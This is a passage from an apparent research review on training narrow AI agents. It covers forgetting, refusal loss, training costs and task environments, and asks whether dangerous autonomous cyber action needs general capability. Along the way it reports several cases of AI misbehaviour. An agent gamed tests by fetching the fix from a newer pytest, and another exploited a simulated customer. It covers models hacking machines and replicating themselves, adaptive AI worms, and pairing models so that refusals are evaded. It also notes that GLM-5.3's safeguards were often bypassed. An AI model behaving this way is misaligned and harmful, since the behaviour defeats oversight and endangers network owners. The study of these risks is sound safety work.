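GRPO lost 6.4 points on average, which is less than half of what SFT lost but still a substantial loss. Some individual scores changed more, with a gain of 8 points on a test of mathematics with pictures and a loss of 21 on questions about everyday photographs.

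Luo and colleagues argue that forgetting depends on how the model's behavior changes on the old tasks, so KL divergence on the new task is the wrong thing to measure. It is a good guide to changes on the old tasks only when the old and new tasks are similar. Many versions of GRPO include a penalty for KL divergence on the new task, and in their experiments this penalty slowed learning without reliably reducing forgetting. CPO instead discourages changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks.

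For agents, the evidence is mixed. When Xi and colleagues trained their WebShop model further in the crafting game, the model's WebShop score stayed at 86, and it did slightly better in the game than a model trained only there. But the 4B Arctic-SWE model became less successful at tasks it had already mastered, even though it was trained only by reinforcement learning and only on software repair.

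### Refusals and other safety behavior

Models also learn to refuse harmful requests in training, so later training could weaken their refusals. Few studies have measured refusal in narrow agents before and after that later training. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) uses a language model to score search agents from 1 to 5 on how firmly they refuse, how safe their answers are and how safe their search queries are. The separate query score is useful because an agent could look up dangerous instructions and still decline to pass them on.

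Any such measurement has to compare the specialist with its base model in the same harness, because the harness can have a very large effect on how often a model refuses. According to *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), agents may comply with harmful requests that the same model would refuse in a chat. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5, working as plain tool-calling agents, refused none of the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark. Given a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing, they refused more than 90% without further training. If a specialist refuses nothing, the cause may therefore be the harness rather than its training.

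The forgetting experiments include one related measurement, POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in a picture. Luo and colleagues' model's score fell from 87.2 to 83.7 after GRPO and to 84.6 after SFT. These losses are small, and the training was not agent work. We can infer little from them about refusals, which may be more or less fragile than accuracy.

### The training is narrow, the model is not

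The specialists here are narrow in a weaker sense than a chess program, which can only play chess. Each began as a general model, and further training on one kind of work changed some of its behavior but left most of the rest in place. After five rounds of GRPO on unrelated tasks, Luo and colleagues' model kept 89% of its average score on outside benchmarks. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Swiss* that their 32-billion-parameter software specialist still does well on common general benchmarks. The Tmax agent, which was trained to use a terminal, can also solve competition mathematics.

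A specialist is therefore "narrow" only in where it is unusually reliable for its size, and its limits elsewhere are roughly those of its base model. A 4-billion-parameter agent that matches a much larger model at searching the web still writes code and plans long projects like a small model. But it can attempt both, and a user can give it tools for them. Training an agent for one job will not remove its other abilities, so a developer who wants to prevent it from doing other things has to restrict its tools and access.

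## What a training run costs, and why environments are the bottleneck

The published cost of training a small specialist model can be very low. Normann and colleagues put the processor time for PrivEsc-LLM 4B at $121, which the savings from using it instead of Claude would cover after about 700 successes. Such figures usually cover one successful training run on tasks that already exist. A group starting from scratch also has to build the tasks, run and grade the attempts, and find out which settings work.

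| Cost | What it pays for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | producing attempts and updating the model | $9,202 for SkyRL-Agent |
| Sandboxes | an isolated computer for each attempt | about $3,150 for Tmax's 9B agent |
| Judges | models that grade what a program can't check | $545 for OpenWebRL-4B |
| Search fees | queries to a commercial service | $4,548 on the live web, $17.52 in simulation, for DR-Tulu2-4B's developers |
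| Environments | writing, testing and repairing tasks | papers rarely give a figure |
| Failed experiments | runs that show what doesn't work | papers rarely give a figure |
| Staff | salaries | papers rarely give a figure |

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, gives an unusually detailed cost breakdown for two much larger models. Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the model with about a trillion parameters and $0.9 million for the one with 310 billion. For the larger model, 43.8% of the money went on producing attempts, 43.5% on updating the model and 12.7% on grading. Those shares add up to 100%, so the total excludes the cost of the tasks and the staff.

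### The price of repeating Tmax

Ivison and colleagues used eight servers with H100 processors, two to update the model and six to produce attempts. A run typically took one to two days. They don't say how many processors each server had, but eight is usual. It is also the number implied by the price of Amazon's H100 server, which IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists at $47.757 an hour, or $5.970 per processor. On that assumption, the run took

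8 servers × 8 processors × 24 to 48 hours = 1,536 to 3,072 processor-hours

The rental price of an H100 depends on the seller. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an hourly price of $2.74 from an index of actual transactions and a median advertised rate of $3.53, both for mid-October 2026.

| Price per processor-hour | Processors only | With hosted sandboxes |
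|---|---|---|
| $2.74 (transactions) | $4,200–8,400 | $7,400–11,600 |
| $3.53 (advertised) | $5,400–10,800 | $8,600–14,000 |
| $5.97 (Amazon) | $9,200–18,300 | $12,300–21,500 |

The last column adds the $3,150 that Ivison and colleagues estimate the sandbox company Daytona would have charged for one run. They ran the sandboxes on their own machines, so this price applies to a group without its own machines. At the transaction price, sandboxes make up 27% to 43% of the total, even though they use no graphics processors. Unit tests decide the reward, so there are no judge or search fees.

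Repeating the run with the published tasks and code would therefore probably cost around $10,000. That cost may not fall soon. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported early in 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40%, and prices rose again in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The $2 an hour that Shen and colleagues assumed for SERA in January is already too low.

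### What the final run leaves out

Ivison and colleagues trained the 9B model 13 times to compare 13 datasets. If each run took as long as estimated above, the comparison would cost $96,000 to $150,000 at the transaction price, including sandboxes. They also trained models of other sizes and ran pilot experiments on stability. They found that engineering work to make the sandboxes more reliable could allow a run that would otherwise collapse after 300 updates to train smoothly for 1,000.

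Raoof and colleagues put even more of their effort into trials. To choose training data for imitation, they tested 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 recordings from each. At 160 processor-hours per model, this took 15,200 processor-hours. Their main reinforcement-learning run took 24 older processors about 46 hours, or 1,104 processor-hours. The two kinds of training aren't directly comparable, but the search for good data clearly used far more computation. The search was worth doing because scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranged from 0.4% to 10.9% depending on the source.

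Building the tasks could also cost more than training on them. Ivison and colleagues give no price for having large models write, inspect and repair the 14,601 original Tmax tasks. At a dollar a task, that work would cost more than the entire final run at the transaction price. A month of an experienced engineer's time would probably cost at least as much again.

These are mostly costs of being first. A later group can download the tasks, copy the settings and pay only for the run.

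### Lean4AgenticRL

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did roughly that in *Lean4AgenticRL*. They trained models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on tasks from Tmax and SWE-rebench, and put their effort into the reward instead.

Their agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug and checking the fix. Large general models translate the plan into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and state what each stage should achieve. They also work out which stage each of the agent's steps belongs to. Programs then check whether a stage met its conditions where they can, and a language model judges the rest. The reward for a step is

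r = α + 0.5β if the attempt succeeded, and α + 0.2β if it failed

where α is +1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and β is +1 if the stage met its conditions and −1 if it did not. In a failed attempt, a step in a good stage gets −0.8 and a step in a bad one gets −1.2. Pointless steps, such as running the same command a third time in a row, get −1 or less, even in a successful attempt.

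Wang and colleagues use these finer rewards only when every attempt at a task fails or at least three quarters succeed. Even if every attempt fails, the attempts can reach different stages, so the group can still contribute to the update. The method gets some use out of tasks that would otherwise be too hard or too easy.

| Model | Processor-hours of special training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
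|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | – | 44.0% | 16.1% |
| Tmax-9B | 1,536–3,072 (H100, estimated) | 53.5% | 27.6% |
| LAR-9B | 10,240 (H200) | 64.2% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | – | 83.0% | 69.6% |
| LAR-27B | 15,360 (H200) | 84.2% | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues trained each of their two LAR models on 64 H200 processors, the smaller for 160 hours and the larger for 240. At the H100's transaction price, those runs would cost about $28,000 and $42,000. These estimates are probably low, because the H200 is a newer chip that usually rents for more.

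Training LAR-9B took three to seven times as many processor-hours as training Tmax-9B. On command-line tasks it scored less than 2 points higher than Tmax-9B, a difference that could be due to chance. It led by 10.7 points in software repair, but it had been trained on repair tasks from SWE-rebench and Tmax-9B had not. At 27 billion parameters, training added 7.7 points on Terminal-Bench to a base model that was already strong.

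A short experiment using the same tasks and number of updates gives better evidence that the finer rewards themselves help. On software repair, ordinary GRPO improved for 15 updates but had lost nearly all of its gain by the 20th, while training with the finer rewards kept improving for all 30.

The processor-hours don't include running the large models that labelled the attempts. The 9B run made about 164,000 attempts, at 1,024 per update. Wang and colleagues don't report what labelling cost, but if it were ten cents an attempt, it would add about $16,000.

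### Why usable tasks are scarce

A training task's environment has to build every time it is used. When Ivison and colleagues prepared other groups' datasets for their comparison, they had to drop 510 of the 5,648 tasks in one dataset, nearly all because a basic system utility was incompatible with their harness. Tests can also give different results on the same code. Xiaomi runs the tests eight times on the original and corrected code and rejects a task if the results vary.

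The task must also be solvable. In a sample of 250 tasks from the repaired Tmax collection, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49% in one attempt and 60% at least once in eight attempts. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 40% are unsolvable rather than just hard.

Difficulty depends on the model as much as on the task, so a collection of environments becomes less useful as models improve. Fan and colleagues kept about one in 375 public environments, partly because many were too easy for Claude Opus 5. A developer of a 4-billion-parameter model can use many of the discarded tasks. The shortage is therefore much worse for frontier laboratories than for people who train small, specialized models.

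Making sure the tests judge solutions correctly takes the most work. Xiaomi has a coding agent attempt each task four times, and a second agent judges the patches without relying on the test results. If a patch passes the tests but the second agent judges it wrong, the task may need stricter tests. If a patch fails but the second agent judges it right, the tests may require something that isn't in the instructions.

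An agent can pass even accurate tests by finding the answer somewhere else. In one of Xiaomi's examples, an agent assigned to fix a bug in pytest, a testing tool, installed a newer version of pytest and looked for the fix there. Xiaomi now cuts off network access and deletes leftover files that could reveal the solution. It also has a second agent search each environment for shortcuts, and repeats the cleaning until that agent finds none. This second agent found many shortcuts that Xiaomi's staff had not seen in training.

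Better checks seem to improve training. The 9B Tmax model scored 59.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite after training on the unrepaired tasks and 65.6% after training on the repaired ones, a difference of about twice its standard error. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the difference was only 2.3 points.

### Four ways to make tasks

The cheapest source of tasks is existing code. SWE-Smith took public repositories that could run in a container, introduced bugs that made existing tests fail, and had a language model write a report for each bug. One working container can support many bugs, which helps explain how the collection reached 59,000 tasks. However, 95% of the tasks are software engineering, and the correct code is public. Training on SWE-Smith still raised Tmax's 9B base model to 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the revised comparison, close to the 29.6% it reached with Tmax's own tasks.

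A language model can also invent tasks from scratch, even if it is no stronger than the model being trained. Qwen 3.5 9B wrote, checked and repaired 3,100 tasks, and training on them raised its score on the same benchmark from 20.5% to 27.3%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that making a problem is often easier than solving it, as with a sudoku. They expect the approach to work less well for large codebases, which are hard to invent.

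Simulation suits office work, where the real software may be slow, expensive or impossible to reset. Xiaomi builds local imitations of business programs that reproduce their operations and error messages. One agent plans a workplace, others fill it with documents and database records, and a reviewer checks that names, dates and totals agree. Another agent then explores the simulated workplace and writes tasks, each with a list of things to check. Xiaomi produced thousands of environments this way.

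People can also write the tasks. Xiaomi collected real programming requests from its employees, which are probably closer to ordinary work than anything a model would invent. But expert labor is expensive and doesn't guarantee quality, as the defects in Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed.

### Bought tasks and free ones

Xiaomi also licensed tasks from commercial vendors but did not publish the price. The Tmax run is estimated to cost $7,400 to $11,600 and uses 13,565 tasks, so training costs 54 to 85 cents per task. A buyer who paid more than that per task would spend more on tasks than on training. If a hand-built task took a day of skilled work and cost $500, a thousand of them would cost $500,000. A company that spends $2.6 million on one training run might pay that, but most university groups could not.

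Developers may not need to build their own training tasks. The 13 collections in Ivison and colleagues' comparison contain about 160,000 tasks. Xiaomi has since released about 7,000 more, along with its training software and a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate its larger ones. Xiaomi then trained that model separately in each domain.

| Domain | Tasks released | How success is checked | Test | Qwen3.5-9B | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
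|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 3,000 | unit tests | SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| Office and knowledge work | 1,000 | model with a rubric | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| Web design | 2,000 | visual grading | Xiaomi's own | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |
| Cybersecurity | 1,000 | fixed rules | Xiaomi's own | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |

A thousand training tasks were apparently enough to add nearly 16 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although that figure comes from a single attempt at each of 89 test tasks. The model also had a head start from imitating recordings of models that cost millions of dollars to train. Xiaomi made two of the four tests itself, and those two resemble the training tasks.

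The tasks need not be elaborate either. Raoof and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on eight collections of tasks. The best results came from competitive-programming problems rewritten as single Python functions, with solutions of about 20 lines. These problems all used the same container, and none required searching through a repository. Even on software repair, the model scored 35.7% after training on them, compared with 24.3% after training on SWE-Smith. The model had already imitated recordings of SWE-Smith tasks, so it may have had less left to learn from them.

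### Work that is hard to practise

All these methods rely on copying a task, resetting it and checking the result within minutes or hours. Some work doesn't allow that, however much a developer spends on processors.

The environment is most clearly the bottleneck when tasks are slow. Training Tmax takes 500 updates, one after another. More computers can run the 256 attempts for each update at the same time, but they can't make any single attempt finish sooner. If each attempt took a day, training would take 500 days. Ivison and colleagues allow attempts from versions of the model up to four updates old, which might cut this to about four months. If each attempt took a month, as a trial of a new battery might, even the shorter schedule would last ten years.

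Physical work adds the cost of equipment. A software container resets in seconds, but a laboratory bench needs cleaning and new materials between attempts. Running 256 attempts in parallel would also require 256 benches. A simulator avoids these problems if it is accurate enough, but building an accurate one may require most of the knowledge the agent was supposed to learn.

Work that is hard to check is less of an obstacle than it used to be. For open-ended web design, Xiaomi has a model compare finished pages from several attempts and reward the better ones. It also released about 1,000 music-generation tasks, and training raised the score on its internal music test from 45.7 to 52.5. But a higher score from a grader doesn't prove people prefer the music. For business strategy or scientific judgment, the right answer may not be known for years, and an agent could learn to sound convincing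 rather than be right.

Live targets are also difficult to train on, because an agent that negotiates, trades or deals with the public affects people who react to it, and they won't take part in 128,000 practice attempts. Developers have to use simulated people or copied websites instead. Copied websites worked for Microsoft's web agents because a copied site behaves much like the original. Simulated people worked less well for Zeng and colleagues, whose customer-service agent learned to exploit a predictable simulated customer.

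The cost of training a specialist therefore depends mainly on whether someone can build a good imitation of the work. Privilege escalation was cheap to train partly because a test machine is quick to copy and success can be checked exactly. A job without those advantages could cost far more to train for, or be impossible to train this way, even if it seems no harder to a person. The barrier can also disappear quickly, because once one group has built and published good environments, everyone else can use them for free.

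## Does dangerous autonomous action require general capability?

Dangerous autonomy here means sustained harmful action without human steering. An example is an agent that breaks into a network, keeps its access for weeks and decides for itself what to do next. The term excludes an agent that performs one step of a break-in while a person reads the output and chooses the next step. That agent makes a human operator more effective and may do just as much damage, but it stops when the operator stops.

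*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways dangerous autonomy could begin. A person could launch a harmful agent and leave it alone, or an agent could start acting on its own initiative. The second requires a propensity to act that way as well as the ability. Models trained for one kind of work matter mostly for the first.

### The decomposition argument

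The argument that narrow models are enough has three premises:

1. A harmful operation splits into separate skills.
2. A developer can check each skill automatically and train a small model in it cheaply.
3. Something can join the skills into one operation.

If all three hold, someone could assemble dangerous autonomy from cheap parts, none of them generally capable.

Security evaluators rely on something like the first premise when they design tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and, AISI estimates, would take a human expert about 20 hours. The designers know the steps because they built the network, but an attacker on a real network discovers along the way which skills are needed. Someone relying on specialist models would have to train them for many situations that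 never arise, and would still miss some that do. Those gaps can lead to failure, as they did for PrivEsc-LLM 4B on the one class of weakness missing from its training.

The second premise holds for some skills, with PrivEsc-LLM 4B again the best example, but it is doubtful for harder ones. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, using 898 real flaws. Success can be checked nearly as exactly as in privilege escalation, because the agent has to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by succeeding. A second agent then checks that it used the intended flaw. Training is difficult because successes are rare. GLM-5.1, a large open model, succeeded on four of the 898 tasks. If a small model did no better and made its attempts in groups of eight, every attempt would fail in at least 96% of the groups, and the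 model would learn nothing from them. It could start with easier tasks or imitate a stronger model, but even the strongest model tested, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded on only 157 tasks.

Further training can improve this skill in a large model. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to training after the base model was finished, and reports that the model's scores on such tasks more than doubled.

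The third premise is the hardest to satisfy. If a person joins the skills, the result is a tool. A fixed program can join them if every target needs the same steps, as in AISLE's code-scanning pipeline, but it cannot respond to anything its author didn't foresee. A model could join them, but in the AgentFloor tests even GPT-5 rarely completed tasks that required long planning.

The security company Irregular found the same difficulty when it tested Kimi K3, an open general model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, it concluded that the model seems to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in staying coherent, recovering from setbacks and finishing what it started. An earlier open model, GLM-5.2, often completed the first stages of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios but never finished one.

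### The arithmetic of a 32-step chain

If an operation has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened at the others, the whole operation succeeds with probability

P = pⁿ

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 72% |
| 0.90, with one retry after every failure | 72% |
| 0.90, with one retry, but the agent notices only half its failures | 16% |
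| 0.99, except for one unpractised step at 0.10 | 7% |

The first three rows favor specialists because specialized training mainly improves reliability, and a few percentage points per step make a large difference over 32 steps. But a single gap in that training removes most of the advantage, as the last row shows, and this favors generality.

Retries can support either answer. One retry raises a step's reliability from 0.90 to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, but only if the agent notices that it failed. Noticing failure may be a fairly general skill. A program can report that a command returned an error, but it takes some understanding to see that a command ran correctly and achieved nothing useful.

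The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but failures often share a cause, and then an agent is more likely to complete a long chain than the formula predicts. Suppose an agent understands the network in 90% of its runs and completes every step, and in the other 10% misunderstands it and completes none. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but the agent completes the whole chain in 90% of runs, not the 3% the formula predicts.

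A second attempt helps little if the agent repeats the same mistake, as PrivEsc-LLM 4B did on the class it had not practised. In a real network, a failed attempt can also alert a defender, which lowers the chance of success at every later step.

The later checkpoints in The Last Ones are also harder, requiring longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed. Published results give a rough check on how much this matters. In a joint test by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

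| | Average steps | Reliability per step that would give this average | Completions this predicts | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 0.96 | 25% | 1 of 10 |
| Strongest US models | 28.5 | 0.993 | 80% | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Both groups completed the network less often than they would have if the steps were equally hard and independent. This would happen if later steps were harder, but ten attempts per model are too few to be sure. The per-step figures also include the agents' retries, since a run ends only when the model stops or reaches its text limit.

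An attacker with many targets may not need a reliable agent. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and attempts are independent, 20 attempts give about a 46% chance of at least one success. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes something similar in an isolated test network, where a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor ran a program that copied itself between machines. Individual attempts were prone to fail, but the copies could keep retrying difficult targets until an attempt succeeded. This is the best reply to the argument that an agent's chance of success falls with each step a task requires, though it applies only where repeated failure has no consequences.

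### Open models on short tasks and long ones

If only separate skills mattered, a model that caught up on individual tasks should also catch up on whole operations. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) allows a rough test. AISI gave two large open models 70 narrow security tasks, with five attempts at each, and then ran them on The Last Ones.

| Open model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
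|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

Both models were further behind on the long operation, as someone who thinks generality matters would expect. But AISI has few simulated networks and many narrow tasks, so it treats the second column as weaker evidence. The lag is also a coarse measure, since the difference between four and seven months for GLM-5.2 is a single version of Claude Opus.

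AISI also could not tell why the models stopped. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The decomposition argument depends on whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular security skill, which narrow training might supply, or was unable to sustain a long plan.

Open models have kept advancing despite the gap on long operations. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) reports that an open model released in October matched a closed one from June on three new networks with stronger defenses, though neither completed the hardest network. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the open model's developer, Moonshot, said in October that it had reduced the model's offensive abilities. Either the reduction was small or the model's general ability made up for much of it, and the results don't show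 which.

All of these are very large general models, so AISI's comparison does not show how a team of small specialists would perform. It is still relevant to whether long operations need something beyond separate skills.

### Did the skills come from general improvement?

Anthropic has said that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer could create a dangerous specialist skill without aiming for it, and general capability would be sufficient to produce one. This doesn't show that general capability is necessary, because there may be other ways to produce the same skill.

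Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a less clear case. In the model card, Z.ai describes the model's security ability as emergent and says it grew faster than the company expected. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai specifically trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. General and targeted training probably both contributed, but no published experiment separates their effects.

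A model's security ability can be ahead of or behind its general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, on overall capability, but level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on security, so its security skills were about two months ahead of its general level. Epoch AI found the reverse for leading open models as a group. They have trailed closed models by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, while Barry reports a longer lag on Epoch's security index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

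So one kind of ability can be a few months ahead of the other, but in large models the gap has not been much larger than that. Their rates of progress are similar too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of security task the best models could complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. Results from the research group METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks.

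### A common factor across benchmarks

Statisticians have a standard way to ask whether many abilities reflect one. In factor analysis, a model's score on a test, measured relative to other models, is

x = λg + u

where g is the model's general ability, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and u is whatever is specific to the test, including chance. If g accounts for most of the variation, a model that does well on one test will usually do well on the others.

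Several studies find that a single common factor explains most of the variation in models' benchmark scores. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac (2024) reduced a public leaderboard of 3,862 models to 591 distinct ones and found that one factor explained 66% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, but also finds up to three factors that were stronger than chance would produce.

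Even if general ability explains 75% of the variance in scores on a typical test, there is still considerable room for specialization. Among models with identical general ability, the standard deviation of those scores would be half what it is among all models, since √0.25 = 0.5.

Some pairs of skills are also much less correlated than the overall figure suggests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds positive correlations between all its main benchmarks, but the correlation between writing code and hard general knowledge is only 0.04. The samples for some pairs are tiny, so the exact figure is unreliable.

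The larger problem is that a common factor doesn't show that one skill depends on another. A developer who adds data and computing power usually improves many skills at once, so the skills would rise together even if they were independent. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies both increase with age in the same way, though neither causes the other. The common factor reflects how developers have built models so far, and developers who train a specialist deliberately depart from that approach.

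Models can differ widely at a hard skill, as results on ExploitGym show. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 120, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4 and 15 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on only seven, but it made a fifth as many model calls per task as Opus 4.6 and may have given up or refused early. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at turning flaws into attacks, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. It is less clear that the model was far ahead at finding flaws.

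A modest general improvement can carry a model past the point where many difficult tasks become possible, so a tenfold difference in results doesn't require a tenfold difference in ability. But models' abilities are uneven across skills, which makes overall capability a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

### Tests of self-replication

Autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to a new computer and starts the copy running, directly tests whether the model can combine skills. It matters for control because switching off one machine would not stop the copies running on others.

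RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests, divided replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights (its parameters), setting up a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 families of tasks when it had ten tries. But the tests scored each part separately, so they could not show whether the model could carry out the full process. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) found that the main obstacles to persistent replication included keeping track of context and making decisions across several agents, which are problems of putting the parts together.

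Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the parts together by requiring each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine, copy a complete model and its software there, and get the copy to answer requests. The results leave out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Kind | Runs with a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | closed | 0 of 47 |
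| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B, 3B active | open | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | 16 of 48 (33%) |

Qwen3.6-27B fits on one server processor and had no special training for the task, yet it did better than two frontier models from the year before. Its tie with GPT-5.4 is less meaningful because the closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied those of the larger Qwen model, and they used different harnesses.

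The runs also show that some steps in a chain can be much less reliable than others. Of Qwen3.6-27B's 32 failed runs, 31 failed at one of two steps, and the other steps almost never failed. Narrow practice could help in such a case. Air and colleagues say that special training could plausibly raise the success rate, though they did not try it.

In a further demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of four machines in four countries in under three hours. A person chose the goal and the targets, but no one helped or steered the model after the first instruction.

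The conditions were very favorable for the agent. It knew each target's address, and each target had one easy weakness and no defenses. Targets needed a powerful graphics processor, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence on autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, and the newer results are stronger. But none of the 19 studies they reviewed gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use, and the newer results don't either, because they come from tests against undefended machines.

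The replication tests also provide little evidence about whether a model would start such an operation unprompted. Air and colleagues cite AISI's finding that models made no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as success rates on replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

### Combining models, and people who do the planning

The general ability used in a harmful operation can come from a different model than the one that does the harm. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weaker one that did not. They used the strong model for the difficult but harmless part of a task and the weak model for the easy but harmful part.

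In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Across 300 examples, Claude 3 Opus never produced one alone, and Llama 2 70B did so in at most 3% of cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. When the task was split and Llama did both parts, it also succeeded in only 3%, so the gain came from adding the stronger model.

This was the largest gain among the pairs. Mistral 7B already succeeded 24% of the time alone, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised that to 50%. GPT-4 graded the programs, so the success rates also depend on its judgment.

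A person chose how to split that task. Jones and colleagues also had a weak model propose innocent subtasks, which worked for some other goals. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) later confirmed that the benefit comes from the strong model's answers, and found that training a model to split tasks increases that benefit. Splitting made the results worse when the strong model was willing to answer directly.

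These experiments show that misuse does not require a single model that is both highly capable and complies with harmful requests. This is a more limited finding than the one often drawn from them, that weak models are dangerous in combination, because the system still included a capable general model, as in ToolOrchestra. A company that serves a strong model therefore would not prevent this kind of misuse by having the model refuse every openly harmful request.

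People can supply the general ability too. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects attackers to manage teams of agents through the stages of an intrusion, checking on them only occasionally. The person sets the direction, notices when something has gone wrong and decides what to try next. Narrow agents suit this because the person can choose the right one for each step. This arrangement falls short of dangerous autonomy because a person is still steering, but the line blurs as that person intervenes less often, say once a month instead of once an hour.

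### What each side can reasonably claim

Dangerous autonomous action does not strictly require general capability. Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine, have no general capability, yet they have done sustained damage without human steering for decades. A worm does the same few things everywhere, which is enough if many machines share a weakness. A small model trained on a dozen kinds of weakness could do the same with more variety. It could fail on most targets and still do great harm, because the attacker only needs some attempts to succeed.

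The argument for generality is that an operation can continue after defenders respond only if it can handle situations its author didn't foresee. An ordinary worm can't adapt, so it stops once defenders learn how it works and fix the weakness it uses. By the chain arithmetic, a system that is excellent at 31 steps and poor at one will usually fail, and nobody can train in advance for a step they haven't thought of. AISI's and Irregular's results fit this view, since the models that went furthest in long attacks were all broadly capable. Narrow training also depends on progress in general models, as several of the earlier cases showed.

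The two arguments concern different harms. Narrow ability is enough for repetitive attacks on similar, poorly defended targets. On present evidence, long operations against defenders who react seem to need general ability, which either a model or a person could supply.

That conclusion is less reassuring than it may sound, because general capability can be cheap and loosely controlled. Qwen3.6-27B is a small general model, and larger open models are also cheap to use. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, but AISI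 also found that safeguards did little to impede its tests of open models.

An attacker who can download a capable general model has less reason to build a set of specialist models. Specialist models still have an advantage when the attacker has little hardware, and they may be more reliable at the steps they were trained on.

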